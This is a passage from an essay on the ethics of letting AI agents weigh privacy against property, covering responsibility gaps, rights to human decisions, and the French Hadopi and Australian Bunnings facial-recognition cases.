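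The agent in Ana's building decides only about one bicycle and one night's log. On a narrow reading of the exception, it may do so, because the residents' rule (search the log, but open messages only with consent) already ranks the two values for this purpose, and the agent just applies the ranking. Moor's text supports the narrow reading. He wrote that the exception would not limit computers very much, because our basic values stay fairly constant and people rarely decide to change them.

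But a computer can apply a ranking only if somebody has made one. Suppose a landlord installs the same agent in 200 buildings and tells it to weigh each case on its merits. A year later, somebody reviews its decisions and finds that it opened residents' messages after nearly every theft of more than about $3,000, and hardly ever after a smaller one. No resident, manager or programmer chose that figure, yet everyone in those buildings has lived for a year under the agent's fairly exact ranking of property and privacy. On a broad reading, Moor's exception forbids this too, because it makes no difference to the residents whether the agent announced the priority in advance or built it up case by case.

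Human judges also make general law from single cases. But they disagree with one another and higher courts correct them, so a ranking of rights usually emerges slowly and in public. Two hundred copies of one agent could settle on a ranking in their first week without anyone noticing.

In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson (2025) doubts that people can keep to Moor's exception. She argues that computers can't be stopped from choosing values, because of the nature of values and the way they are intertwined with computer decision-making. In the building, for example, a designer who has the agent measure losses in dollars would tilt it slightly towards Ana, since a bicycle has a price and a neighbour's embarrassment doesn't. If every design involves choices like this, the narrow reading permits a neutral rule-following that never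 occurs, while the broad reading forbids almost every useful system.

The best way to preserve what Moor wanted is probably to apply the exception to the overall pattern of decisions. The agent could weigh individual cases, as long as people regularly examine the priorities its decisions reflect as a whole and can change them. This review would have caught the $3,000 threshold, but it would have to involve the residents, because a landlord who liked the threshold would have no reason to question it.

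### Acting for the right reasons

For Moor, the case for a computer decision maker depends on its competence and the consequences of using it. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that these two considerations are not enough. They were writing about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person directing them.

*Should we stop killer robots* (2015) describes what it calls the anti-codifiability objection to autonomous weapons. According to this objection, programmers would have to replicate human moral judgement in the weapon, but moral judgement can't be turned into a list of rules. The objection has weakened now that programs learn from examples. Formosa and Ryan point out in *Making Moral Machines* that people also struggle to write down an algorithm for playing Go like an expert, yet AI systems became experts at it.

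Their other objection applies however well the weapon decides. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a paper that rejects the argument, summarises it as the claim that even if these weapons made moral decisions as good as ours, using them in war would be wrong because they cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. Purves and his co-authors compared the weapons with a racist soldier who obeys every rule of war but fights because he wants to kill people of another race. Most people would not want their army to send him, even if he killed only people whom a decent soldier would also have killed. The three philosophers thought that the lack of right reasons always counts against such weapons, but that much better decisions could outweigh it, so it does not justify an absolute ban.

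Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, explains why a computer might be unable to act for moral reasons. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and protect the vulnerable without feeling pity or guilt. Véliz thinks that algorithms are partly like this, and that neither they nor the zombies are moral agents, because they lack sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. One of her examples is a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. The person's aching arms only trigger an instruction. They are not a reason for the robot, which has no desire to relieve them and no idea what aching arms feel like. Véliz writes that for an AI that feels nothing, values will at most be "items on a list", perhaps with numbers for how much each one weighs. This description fits an agent running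 Alexy's formula almost exactly.

Véliz also expects such machines to make mistakes, because their instructions are only stand-ins for moral reasons. A programmer who wants a robot to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry, and the robot would refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but sooner or later another case will come up that nobody thought of.

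Véliz's claim that you can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons, is less true of agents built on language models. If a resident tells such an agent that she is hiding from a violent former partner, and that the log shows when she comes home, the agent may well call off the search. Véliz could reply that the agent still doesn't care what happens to the resident. That may be true, but the objection would then rest on the agent's lack of feeling rather than its rigidity.

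Philosophers also disagree about whether moral agency requires feeling. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an entity with no conscious experience could act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality. Part of the argument is that people often believe or want things without any particular feeling. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and someone can want a marker for the whiteboard without a sensation of wanting it. Véliz could answer that the person who wants the marker has feelings at other times, and that nothing would matter to that person without them. Semler's conclusion is also about what somebody could build in principle, so it doesn't show that the agent in Ana's building responds to moral reasons today.

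Ana's neighbours may not need to resolve this. They want their messages to stay closed unless there is a good enough reason to open them, and they want a sound justification if someone does. Neither depends on the decision maker's motives. Suppose the manager has the final call and refuses to open the messages purely out of dislike for Ana. Ana can fairly resent the spite, but the refusal is still justified because opening the messages would expose forty people's secrets for weak evidence.

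Motives do help predict the next decision. The manager who was right to refuse Ana may later open everyone's messages for a friend. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that weapons incapable of acting for the wrong reason are morally preferable to ordinary troops, who are likely, but not certain, to act for the right one. The same argument has some force in the building, since a manager who reads forty people's messages may enjoy the gossip and remember it when the leases come up for renewal. But an agent with no bad motives of its own can still carry out instructions from a landlord who has them.

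None of this fully answers a complaint about respect. If a search reveals a man's illness, he may feel that someone who knows what it is like to have something to hide should have made the decision, however good the justification. This seems to be what remains of Weizenbaum's objection once Moor has answered the part about competence, and wanting such a person to decide is reasonable when the stakes are high. Few people would insist on it for one night's door log. Even when the search covers medical messages, the man might want a human to make the decision and a machine to read the messages.

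### Whether to build artificial moral agents

Even if a machine's decisions can sometimes be good enough, it doesn't follow that anyone should build machines to make moral judgements. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) make the best-known case against doing so in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They use "artificial moral agent" to mean a robot that reasons about moral questions, beyond safety and security, without human input at the time. They examined the reasons researchers had given for building such machines and found them all inadequate.

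One reason given for building moral machines is that they are inevitable, because robots are moving into hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role in it. For example, an AI system called Corti listens to emergency calls and warns the operator when the caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on its warnings, but the operator makes the decisions.

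Another reason given for building moral reasoning into robots is that it would stop them from harming people. Critics answer that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines without it, by adding safety features (such as the guard over a lawnmower's blades) or limiting where people use them.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that machines should prevent people from misusing them, because the right response depends so much on context. In one example, a woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner, but the breathalyser in her car keeps the engine from starting. They argue that we could confirm that machines reason better than people about morality only if we already knew the moral truth. Even if machines were better, we might lose moral skills that we need for a good life by handing over our decisions. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that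 supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

In Ana's building, their advice would mean limiting what the agent can access. If it can't open the messages, it can't wrongly decide to read them, and nobody has to program it with a view about what they are worth. This is cheap and effective, and any landlord should consider it before trying anything more complicated.

But the agent still has the log, and Formosa and Ryan argue that safety is not enough when doing nothing allows harm, when one person's safety competes with another's, or when safety conflicts with another value. A robot built only to be safe might make sure a patient always takes her medicine, even when she has chosen not to. The log presents a similar problem. No setting is simply safe, since keeping it closed protects the neighbours but disadvantages Ana.

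Formosa and Ryan add the condition that leaving the judgement to a person must be impossible, too slow, too inefficient, or for some other reason unnecessary or inappropriate. A self-driving car about to crash easily meets this condition. Ana's request usually doesn't, because the log will still be there in the morning, when the manager is awake. It would be different if someone were wheeling the bicycle through the lobby at 3 a.m. and the agent had seconds to decide whether to lock the front door, shutting in everyone else as well. Including inefficiency weakens the condition, because a company with thousands of buildings would always find it inefficient to pay people to consider stolen bicycles, and this ground could justify automating almost anything.

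Part of the disagreement is about words. In a joint response to the critique, Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019) include in the field both machines designed to avoid unethical consequences and machines designed to behave ethically. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would call many machines of the first kind safe robots and do not object to them. The substantive disagreement is about machines that represent moral considerations and act on them. Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster needs no morals, and defend moral machines of this kind only for some purposes and settings.

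Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend avoiding the issue by restricting the setting, but this is harder with general-purpose AI. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine can't be both generally intelligent and good without making its own moral judgements. That seems right for an assistant that takes any request from anyone, since its designers can't foresee what people will ask for. It doesn't follow that the assistant needs the power to act on every judgement it makes. The agent in Ana's building could discuss the ethics of reading messages without having a password to the archive.

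Formosa and Ryan take the worry about lost moral skills seriously, but they see it as a reason to be careful about how many moral tasks people hand to machines, and which ones. The worry is particularly relevant to any plan that has people review the agent's priorities, because residents who haven't weighed a bicycle against a neighbour's privacy in ten years may be unable to tell whether the $3,000 threshold is too low.

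## Who would answer for the judgement, and by what authority

Even a very good agent will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that after 500 sound decisions, the agent in Ana's building opens a neighbour's messages on weak evidence. The neighbour stole nothing, but the landlord now knows that he is ill. The neighbour wants somebody to explain what happened, apologise and make amends. The manager was asleep when it happened, the company that built the agent has never heard of the neighbour, and the agent would lose nothing by apologising.

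### How responsibility can go missing

The neighbour may have run into what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a harm and there is nobody whom he could fairly hold to account. The standard argument for such gaps comes from two papers, Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) and Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, it runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it.
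2. The people who design, sell and use a sufficiently autonomous machine do not have enough control over what it does in a particular case.
3. The machine itself can't be responsible.
4. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.

Matthias uses "control" to mean that people knew the relevant facts and could freely have chosen to do something else. With an ordinary product, the operating instructions determine who had control. If you burn down your house while using a candle properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not normally explode.

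Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the elevator has changed its own settings since it left the factory. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works, and nobody could have predicted this one. A human supervisor often can't restore control either, because the machine may be too fast or have more information than the supervisor. Matthias mentions a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, which would be unnecessary if an expert were always there to check it.

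Most of Sparrow's argument concerns the third premise. To hold something morally responsible is to treat it as something that can properly be praised or blamed, and so rewarded or punished. Punishment only makes sense if the offender can suffer, in a way that would make us feel we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow thinks that machines will escape their makers' control long before they meet that condition, if they ever do. He compares them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be held responsible for what they do.

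Sparrow then adds the moral premise that in war somebody must be able to answer for each death. He argues that killing people without this accountability treats them "like vermin", so using such weapons would be unethical. That premise would be too strong for Ana's building, where the harm is an opened letter rather than a death, but a weaker one seems right. Just as Thomson's rescuers owed the owner something for breaking open the box, the neighbour deserves at least an explanation from a person who can change what happens next.

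### Making owners and designers answer

The premise about control is the easiest to attack. The landlord could easily have predicted that an agent with access to the archive would one day open the wrong messages, though he could not have predicted that it would open this man's on this night. We hold dog owners responsible on much the same basis. Matthias argues in a footnote that a statistical fact, such as 97% of elevators running close to their best, doesn't answer the question of responsibility because it is no guarantee against errors. That may be true of a single error, but it is much less plausible for the decision to install the machine, since a careful owner would ask about error rates first.

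People also tend to become responsible for a machine's mistakes once they have seen it make them. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre on autonomous weapons argues that there is no responsibility gap when people knowingly deploy a machine that will commit war crimes, and that a gap is most plausible when they didn't know that it could. By that reasoning, the landlord is at fault for the tenth wrongly opened message in Ana's building, though nobody may be at fault for the first.

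Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that a military chain of command already limits what each member may do and divides responsibility among its levels, so a weapon's creators and its civilian and military superiors can answer for what it does within that chain. An apartment building has no chain of command, and neither do most software companies and their customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists the usual obstacles to assigning responsibility, several of them from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. So many people build a system that no single person seems to be at fault, the person who made the mistake is rarely the person who used the program, and companies claim ownership of software without accepting liability for it. Nissenbaum advises keeping accountability separate from the duty to compensate.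 An insurance fund could pay the neighbour without anyone explaining to him why the agent acted as it did.

If the agent only advises, the manager signs every decision and so answers for it, but how far this closes the gap depends on what the manager actually does. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for an AI tool to read the transcripts and evidence in disputes over unemployment benefits and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would then sign or revise. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, and a referee who disagreed would set off an investigation of the discrepancy. Under those conditions, the referee who signs will get the blame but has little of the control that would make the blame fair. Sparrow made a similar point about fighter pilots who decide whether to shoot by looking at icons that a computer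 has already sorted into friends and enemies.

A better rule makes the owner answerable, whoever pressed the button, because the owner chose the system, profits from it and can switch it off. A right of appeal adds the explanation that the neighbour wanted. These measures will not always identify someone at fault, which is also true of the law on ordinary accidents.

### Choices for which nobody should have to answer

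In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, the legal philosopher John Danaher (2022) argues that a responsibility gap can be welcome when people face tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and neither outweighs the other. Any decision then leaves what Bernard Williams called a remainder. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose as well as anyone could and still feel that she failed the other.

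Danaher describes three ways to cope with such choices. We can pretend that nothing was lost, take responsibility and live with the guilt, or hand the decision to someone else. Handing it to another person only moves the burden, as when social media companies pay people to look at traumatic material so that the rest of us don't have to. As far as we know, a machine feels no distress, so giving it the choice would spare everyone, provided we don't then look for a human to blame.

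One objection is that whoever hands over the decision remains responsible for it. Ezio Di Nucci, another philosopher, holds that a hospital's managers would answer for how a machine divided their budget just as they would if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who can't agree on a fair division of a field and take the dispute to an arbitrator. In his view, they are right to do so, and the point of the arrangement is that the division is then no longer their doing. The example illustrates Joseph Raz's theory that legal authorities serve people by doing some of their moral reasoning for them.

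Another objection is that a lottery would spare everyone just as well. Danaher accepts this for some cases, but says that in others the considerations are less finely balanced, so we want something to weigh them. His argument therefore applies to a fairly narrow range of choices, those close enough that blaming anyone would be unfair, but not so close that we might as well toss a coin. Hospital budgets may well fall in that range. Reading forty people's messages to find a bicycle doesn't, because privacy clearly prevails. Searching the door log might, if one of the residents is hiding from a violent former partner.

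Even then, the losing claim survives the decision on Danaher's account, so somebody still owes the woman who made it an acknowledgement that she lost something. A landlord who wants to avoid blame also has an incentive to call his choices tragic. Danaher concedes that people will try this, and wants open discussion before anyone hands such a choice to a machine. In the building, that means the residents should decide which cases count as tragic.

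### Why a good judge still needs authority

Ana thinks a stolen bicycle justifies a search of the log, and her neighbour thinks it doesn't. Either could accept a court's verdict while believing it wrong. The loser can usually appeal. The court publishes its reasons, so others can criticise them and rely on them in the next case. Voters can replace the legislators who wrote the law, and there is some procedure for removing a bad judge. A machine's verdict has none of these safeguards unless somebody adds them.

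Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) deals with this problem in public decisions. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms gather and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part. Danaher adapts an argument from the political philosopher David Estlund. If there are right outcomes by which to judge public decisions, and some group is better than the rest of us at finding them, then it seems decisions would be more legitimate when that group makes them. Estlund was worried about rule by experts, but the same reasoning would also justify giving power to any sufficiently accurate algorithm.

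To resist that conclusion, one has to deny that good outcomes are all that matters. Danaher holds that legitimacy depends partly on results and partly on procedure. A trial in which witnesses were tortured would not become acceptable because its verdict was accurate. His main procedural worry is opacity. People can't contest a decision if the reasons for it are too complex for them to understand, and an official with the power to override the system won't know when to do so.

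Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public. He adds that algorithms do not seem to be bound by such duties in the relevant sense. But the officials who install an algorithm are bound by them. If they owe people reasons, they fail in that duty when they adopt a system that can't supply any.

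Residents who accept a building manager's decisions mostly do so because he has the job and they can complain about him to the landlord, so the agent doesn't need the authority of a supreme court. The residents could give it some authority fairly directly, as the farmers in Danaher's example did when they chose their arbitrator. They could choose the agent for a particular kind of dispute, tell it what to take into account, and keep the power to dismiss it by a vote. Their existing rule about the log and the messages already does much of this. Making the agent an adviser to the manager would help only if he had some authority of his own and understood the advice well enough to reject it.

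### Whether people have a right to a human decision

Some people would refuse all of these arrangements and insist that a human make the judgement. European data protection law already contains a version of this right. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American law professor Aziz Huq (2020) examined the possible justifications for such a right and found that none supports a general one.

One argument for a right to a human decision is that humans are more accurate. But Huq finds that machines often make fewer mistakes in predictions such as who will reoffend, and that adding a human reviewer can make matters worse. He cites a study in which probation officers lowered the accuracy of a risk assessment tool when they overrode it. Another argument is that people need to be able to supply facts the machine doesn't have. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused housing assistance after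 an automated background check flagged her in error, and only a conscientious official put it right. Huq replies that a reviewer who corrects some errors will introduce others, so we should consider the total number of errors. He also doubts that human decisions are more respectful. A welfare claimant may find it humiliating to explain her life to a stranger who takes a dislike to her, and may prefer a machine. Where machines are suitable, he tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

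These are good arguments about predictions, but they don't apply to weighing privacy against property, because nobody can count the errors when people disagree about what an error would be. Huq himself excludes decisions with an ethical component, "at least until it is possible to settle morals by machine". He wrote before language models could discuss a moral problem at length, so his technical grounds for the exclusion are weaker now. But the lack of an agreed answer to check the verdicts against is as much of a problem as it was in 2020.

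Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject defending machines by listing human failings, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Their reason seems right for the neighbour's illness but is harder to believe for a list of key fobs.

The form of the right also matters. *The right to human decision* (2026) distinguishes a right to contest an AI's decision before a human, a right to opt out in favour of a human, and a right to keep machines out of some kinds of decision altogether. Opting out works for a loan applicant but works badly when two people's rights conflict, because there is only one search to decide on. If the neighbour opts for the manager, Ana gets the manager too. Excluding machines would stop the agent from opening messages, but also from refusing to open them when the manager wants to pry.

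That leaves a right to contest, which in privacy cases depends on timing. The landlord can't forget what he has read, so the neighbour's appeal is useful only if it comes before the agent opens the messages. *AllotNet* (2026) proposes a system for allocating humanitarian aid that may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own." That rule fits here because it lets the machine make the final decision only where its mistakes are easy to repair. Under a similar rule in Ana's building, the agent could keep messages closed on its own but would need a person's approval to open them.

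### One ranking in a million cases

One widely used model would weigh privacy against property in much the same way everywhere, whereas a thousand managers would each do it slightly differently.

Consistency has moral value. In 2005 the United States Supreme Court gave judges more discretion by making the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. Huq reports that differences between judges then grew sharply, and by one estimate a defendant assigned to a harsh judge could get a sentence six months longer. Some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists human inconsistency among the reasons for the move towards algorithmic decisions. Ana could fairly complain if her bicycle justified a search in one building but not in an identical one next door, merely because the managers had different temperaments.

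Using the same agent everywhere also makes mistakes uniform. If 1,000 buildings each have their own manager, and one in ten managers opens mail too readily, residents of about 100 buildings suffer. If all 1,000 buildings use the same agent, with a one-in-ten chance that it opens mail too readily, the expected number is still 100, but the actual number will be either none or all of them. The 900 careful managers show everybody that there is another way to handle mail, but a single agent leaves no such comparison. On the other hand, the agent's makers can correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with 100 separate managers.

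Appeals are a poor way to find a systematic mistake, because each one concerns a single case. *The Law of Stop* (2026) distinguishes revisiting a decision, which is what someone refused a loan wants, from halting a model, which is the remedy for systematic errors. Somebody therefore has to look at all the decisions together and have the power to stop them. If the model advised 1,000 managers instead of deciding for them, their decisions would keep some variety, but only as long as they felt free to ignore the advice.

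Legislation also imposes one ranking on millions of people, and most of us don't object to it on that ground. But a legislature, unlike a model, debates the ranking beforehand and can repeal it. Huq adds that human discretion leaves the law's aims partly open, so the law can change as cases come up, although he thinks other institutions could make this possible instead. A model that applied last year's ranking perfectly would produce no dissenting decisions that might lead to a new ranking.

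How much variety in verdicts is worth keeping depends on what causes it. If some managers are careless or prejudiced, we lose nothing by removing the variety they cause. But if Chang is right that some options are on a par, the residents of two buildings can reasonably choose differently, and using a single model for both would take that choice away from them. If each building wrote its own rule and the agent applied it strictly, buildings could still differ while residents of the same building were treated equally.

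### Losing the habit of judging

The worry about lost moral skills, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins also raised, is closely associated with the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Danaher presents it by comparing moral agency to a muscle. If we always let others decide, we never do the hard work of finding out for ourselves what is right, and once we have handed over the hardest choices, we may hand over the rest too.

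People have always delegated moral decisions to others, such as judges, priests and older relatives, without the skill dying out. But when Ana leaves a dispute to the manager, the manager gets practice at deciding, whereas no human does when everybody leaves it to a machine. Danaher advises delegating only some choices and keeping plenty of others for ourselves. However, he would delegate the tragic ones, and we may learn the most from making those.

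Vallor's argument is a prediction about how people change, so it needs evidence as well as philosophy. A fair test would follow the same managers for several years, some with an agent and some without, and then have all of them decide difficult cases alone. It couldn't assume that practice guarantees skill. The probation officers who made the risk tool less accurate assessed offenders for a living, although predicting a crime is a different task from weighing two people's rights.

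An advisory role gives less protection here than one might expect. Danaher cites several studies of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's recommendation to save effort. A manager who approves recommendations at the Nevada pace of five minutes each gets hardly any practice in moral judgement. It would help if he had to write down his own verdict before seeing the agent's. Appeals would give some people regular practice on the disputed cases. Writing a rule takes moral thought, but it keeps the residents in practice only if they revisit the rule from time to time.

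## Two legal cases about machines that protect property at the expense of privacy

Courts and regulators have examined real systems that protect property by intruding on privacy. In France, a public authority traced people, with the help of software, whose internet connections were used to share films and music illegally. In Australia, a chain of hardware stores compared every shopper's face with a list of people it considered high-risk.

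### How France traced file-sharers

French law makes internet subscribers responsible for keeping their connections free of piracy. The duty falls on subscribers because nobody can verify who did the downloading, according to *Hadopi (2009–2026)* by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that has fought the scheme since the French parliament first debated it in 2009. An authority called Hadopi originally ran the scheme, and a larger media regulator, Arcom, took over in January 2022.

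The process starts when film and music industry organisations look for people sharing protected works on peer-to-peer networks, where users exchange files directly. They record each connection's IP address, the number that identifies it online, and send it to the authority with the title of the work. The authority then asks the internet provider for the subscriber's name and contact details.

*Protecting copyright from piracy*, by France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, sets out the three stages of the "graduated response" that follows. The subscriber first gets a warning. A second infringement within six months can bring another warning, this time with proof of receipt. If more infringements occur within a year of that, the authority tells the subscriber that prosecution is possible and may send the file to the public prosecutor. The fine for failing to secure a connection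 is up to €1,500, or €3,000 for a repeat offence.

Parliament created the duty, and a 2010 government decree specified which data the authority could use. Software did most of the matching, linking each file to an address and the address to a name. Officials checked that each report was complete, but mostly by automated means and without assessing the facts. The software made no judgement about whether a pirated film was a good enough reason to identify someone, because the government had already decided that for everyone when it issued the decree.

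A name alone reveals little, but the authority also had the titles. Someone who repeatedly shares films on a particular theme may disclose their politics or sexual orientation. The name might also belong to the wrong person, such as a parent who pays for the connection a teenager uses.

### Why the review needed a person

La Quadrature du Net and three other associations asked the Conseil d'État in 2019 to overturn the decree. In 2021 the French judges referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. They worried that an independent check on every request for a name would stop the authority from doing its job, so they asked whether an automated check might be enough.

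EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) notes that all of the Court's judges sat on the case, which is rare. Their judgment of 30 April 2024, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), allowed most of the scheme. An authority may obtain the names behind IP addresses if internet providers keep names, IP addresses and other records strictly apart, and if officials use the names only to identify suspects and take action against them. But if somebody infringes copyright again after two warnings, a court or an independent administrative body must review the case before officials can again link the person's name to the title of the work, and this review "cannot be entirely automated".

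*Arrêt de la Cour (assemblée plénière)* (2024), the full French text of the judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Union, gives the reasons. The Court held that learning a subscriber's name is not, in principle, a serious interference with privacy. The interference can grow during the procedure because the authority learns another title at each stage. Starting the review at the third stage also kept the scheme workable, since most requests come earlier.

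The French government had argued that any review should be fully automated, describing the task as a purely objective check that each report contained the required information. The Court disagreed in paragraph 148, because the reviewer must be able to strike a fair balance between the needs of a criminal investigation and the suspect's rights to privacy and data protection. In paragraph 149, the Court added that such balancing "requires the intervention of a natural person" (in translation), meaning a human being, especially when the data processing is automatic and on a large scale.

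The judgment therefore makes the strong claim that balancing requires a human, but the Court gave little argument for it. The Court said that a fully automated review could not, in principle, keep access within what is strictly necessary or protect people effectively against abuse. It cited no example of software weighing two rights badly, and France had not proposed software that would weigh them. Whatever one's view of artificial intelligence, the automated review France proposed was not balancing, because it would have passed any report with all the boxes filled in.

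A language model that read the file, considered the subscriber's circumstances and gave reasons would be a different proposal, but the judgment still rules it out as the sole reviewer because the Court wrote that the review may "in no case" be entirely automated. On whether we should want that rule, paragraph 149 offers the view of experienced judges about their own line of work, without comparing human and automated review. A better argument for requiring human involvement would be that a person can answer to the subscriber for the decision, but the Court did not rely on that.

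Although the Court insisted that a human reviewer balance the competing rights, it also did most of the balancing itself. If the evidence suggests only that the subscriber failed to secure the connection, the reviewer must refuse any access that would allow precise conclusions about the subscriber's private life. If it suggests counterfeiting, which here means illegally copying or sharing the works, the reviewer should allow even that access, because a country may treat the offence as serious crime. The result therefore depends largely on which offence the evidence suggests and whether access would allow such conclusions.

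The rest still requires judgement. Four superhero films reveal almost nothing about a subscriber, while four documentaries about leaving a strict religious community might reveal a great deal. The reviewer can hardly tell the difference without looking at the titles, which means another person sees them. A program could sort the obvious cases first. The judgment permits automated checks as long as people carry out checks too, but it doesn't settle how much those people must do. A reviewer who approved a thousand recommendations a day would be no more use than the Nevada referee with five minutes for each ruling.

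The claimants objected to the judgment for a different reason. La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) complains that, outside the exceptional cases, the authority could still obtain identities on a "massive and automated scale". eucrim's article *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* agrees that the Court partly relaxed its earlier strict position on access to stored data.

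This is mainly a complaint about how serious the Court judged the intrusion to be. The judges ruled once that the interference is not serious for the first two warnings, much as the residents of Ana's building ruled once that the agent may search the log, so the machine only has to comply. Someone who thinks a single film title can expose a person will find the first warning as objectionable as the third, and would still object if a clerk did the linking by hand. The Court accepted that the linking could reveal private details even at the first two warnings, but called such cases atypical and relied on the officials' duty to keep what they learn confidential.

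### What France has done since

The case then went back to the Conseil d'État in Paris. On 30 April 2026, two years after the European judgment, the court found two faults in the decree (*Association La Quadrature du Net et autres*, 2026). No law obliged internet providers to keep the data apart, although the culture minister had said that the four main ones already did. Nor did any rule require independent authorisation before officials accessed a subscriber's identity for the third time.

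The judges ordered the prime minister to repeal the unlawful provisions and refused the minister's request for a twelve-month delay. In the meantime, Arcom can still send the first two warnings. For minor offences, it must first establish that the provider kept the data separately.

La Quadrature du Net said the scheme had become a "giant spam machine", since Arcom could send emails but no longer take anyone to court. The group also thought the government might revive the scheme by creating a body to supervise Arcom. The requirement for an independent review had temporarily stopped the only stage that could lead to a fine.

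Rees (2026), in *Hadopi*, reported on 10 September that the prime minister had still not repealed the provisions and that the four associations had gone back to court. The next day, Musset (2026), in *Piratage*, reported that the associations wanted the judges to compel the government to comply with the ruling.

It is also disputed whether the scheme protected much property. In a report for the National Assembly, Arcom (2025) defended the warnings as a unique educational tool, despite their cost, and pointed to an 80% fall in the use of peer-to-peer networks. La Quadrature du Net argues that users simply moved to streaming and direct downloads. If so, the fall reflects a change in how people pirate films, and film-makers may be no better off. Under the proportionality test, this raises doubt about whether the measure works at all, which having a person review each file would not resolve.

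France has meanwhile removed a human check from another part of its campaign against piracy. On 21 July 2026 its parliament passed a law that allows automatic blocking of illegal sports streams during matches. Legouge (2026), in *IPTV pirate*, explains that Arcom will supervise the system, but its staff will no longer have to approve each new address before it is blocked. People can appeal against a block.

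The two policies are easier to reconcile than they look. Blocking a stream doesn't require anyone to learn who was watching it. A website blocked by mistake can also be restored, though its owner may have lost an evening's audience, whereas a disclosure can't be undone.

### Scanning every face at Bunnings

Bunnings piloted facial recognition for two months from November 2018 in response to violence and theft by repeat offenders. According to Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, it then used the technology in at least 62 stores in Victoria and New South Wales until November 2021. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, also gives the number as 62. The law firm Mallesons' *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner* gives 63, perhaps because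 it includes the pilot.

The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology* describes how the software compared faces from the security cameras with a database of people the company considered high-risk. The software alerted staff if it found a match and otherwise deleted the shopper's data, which took 4.17 milliseconds on average, according to Mallesons.

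Again, people made nearly all the decisions that called for moral judgement. The company chose to install the system and decided what could put someone on the watchlist. Someone set the threshold for how similar two faces had to be to count as a match, and the staff decided what to do about an alert. The machine determined only whether two faces met that threshold.

Even so, an employee who reviewed the alerts could not protect most of the people affected. The intrusion at issue was the scan itself, and by the time the employee saw an alert, the system had already scanned everyone who had walked in. A careful employee could spare a wrongly matched shopper an unpleasant conversation, but could not undo the scan. The French reviewer is in a better position, because the law requires the review before anyone makes the sensitive link.

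Australia's Privacy Commissioner ruled against Bunnings in a determination dated 29 October 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Review Tribunal issued decision regarding Bunnings Group* dates the ruling 19 November, and the regulator also places it in November. The Commissioner found that Bunnings had collected sensitive information without the consent the law required, failed to notify shoppers properly and not managed their information openly. The breach affected "likely hundreds of thousands" of people.

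Bunnings appealed to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can reconsider decisions by government bodies. The Tribunal gave its decision on 4 February 2026, according to Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial*. A later notice from the regulator dates the decision to March, but the National Law Review's *Mixed Blessings* (2026) discussed it on 9 February, so the March date can't be right.

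The Tribunal reversed the most important finding. It held that Bunnings could collect the faces without consent under an exemption in the Privacy Act, because facial recognition was a suitable and effective response to crime by repeat offenders, as Bright Law's *Case note* explains. The OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* gives the Tribunal's reasons: Bunnings stores are large and hard to watch, they sell axes, screwdrivers and drills that a violent customer can use as weapons, and the company had limited the data it kept and secured it. The Tribunal still regarded the system as "a significant intrusion into the privacy of individuals", but thought Bunnings was entitled to use it for this limited purpose.

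The Commissioner's other findings stood. Bunnings had not given shoppers adequate notice, and the Tribunal thought the company should have completed a ["formal, structured and documented"](OAIC) risk assessment that considered privacy.

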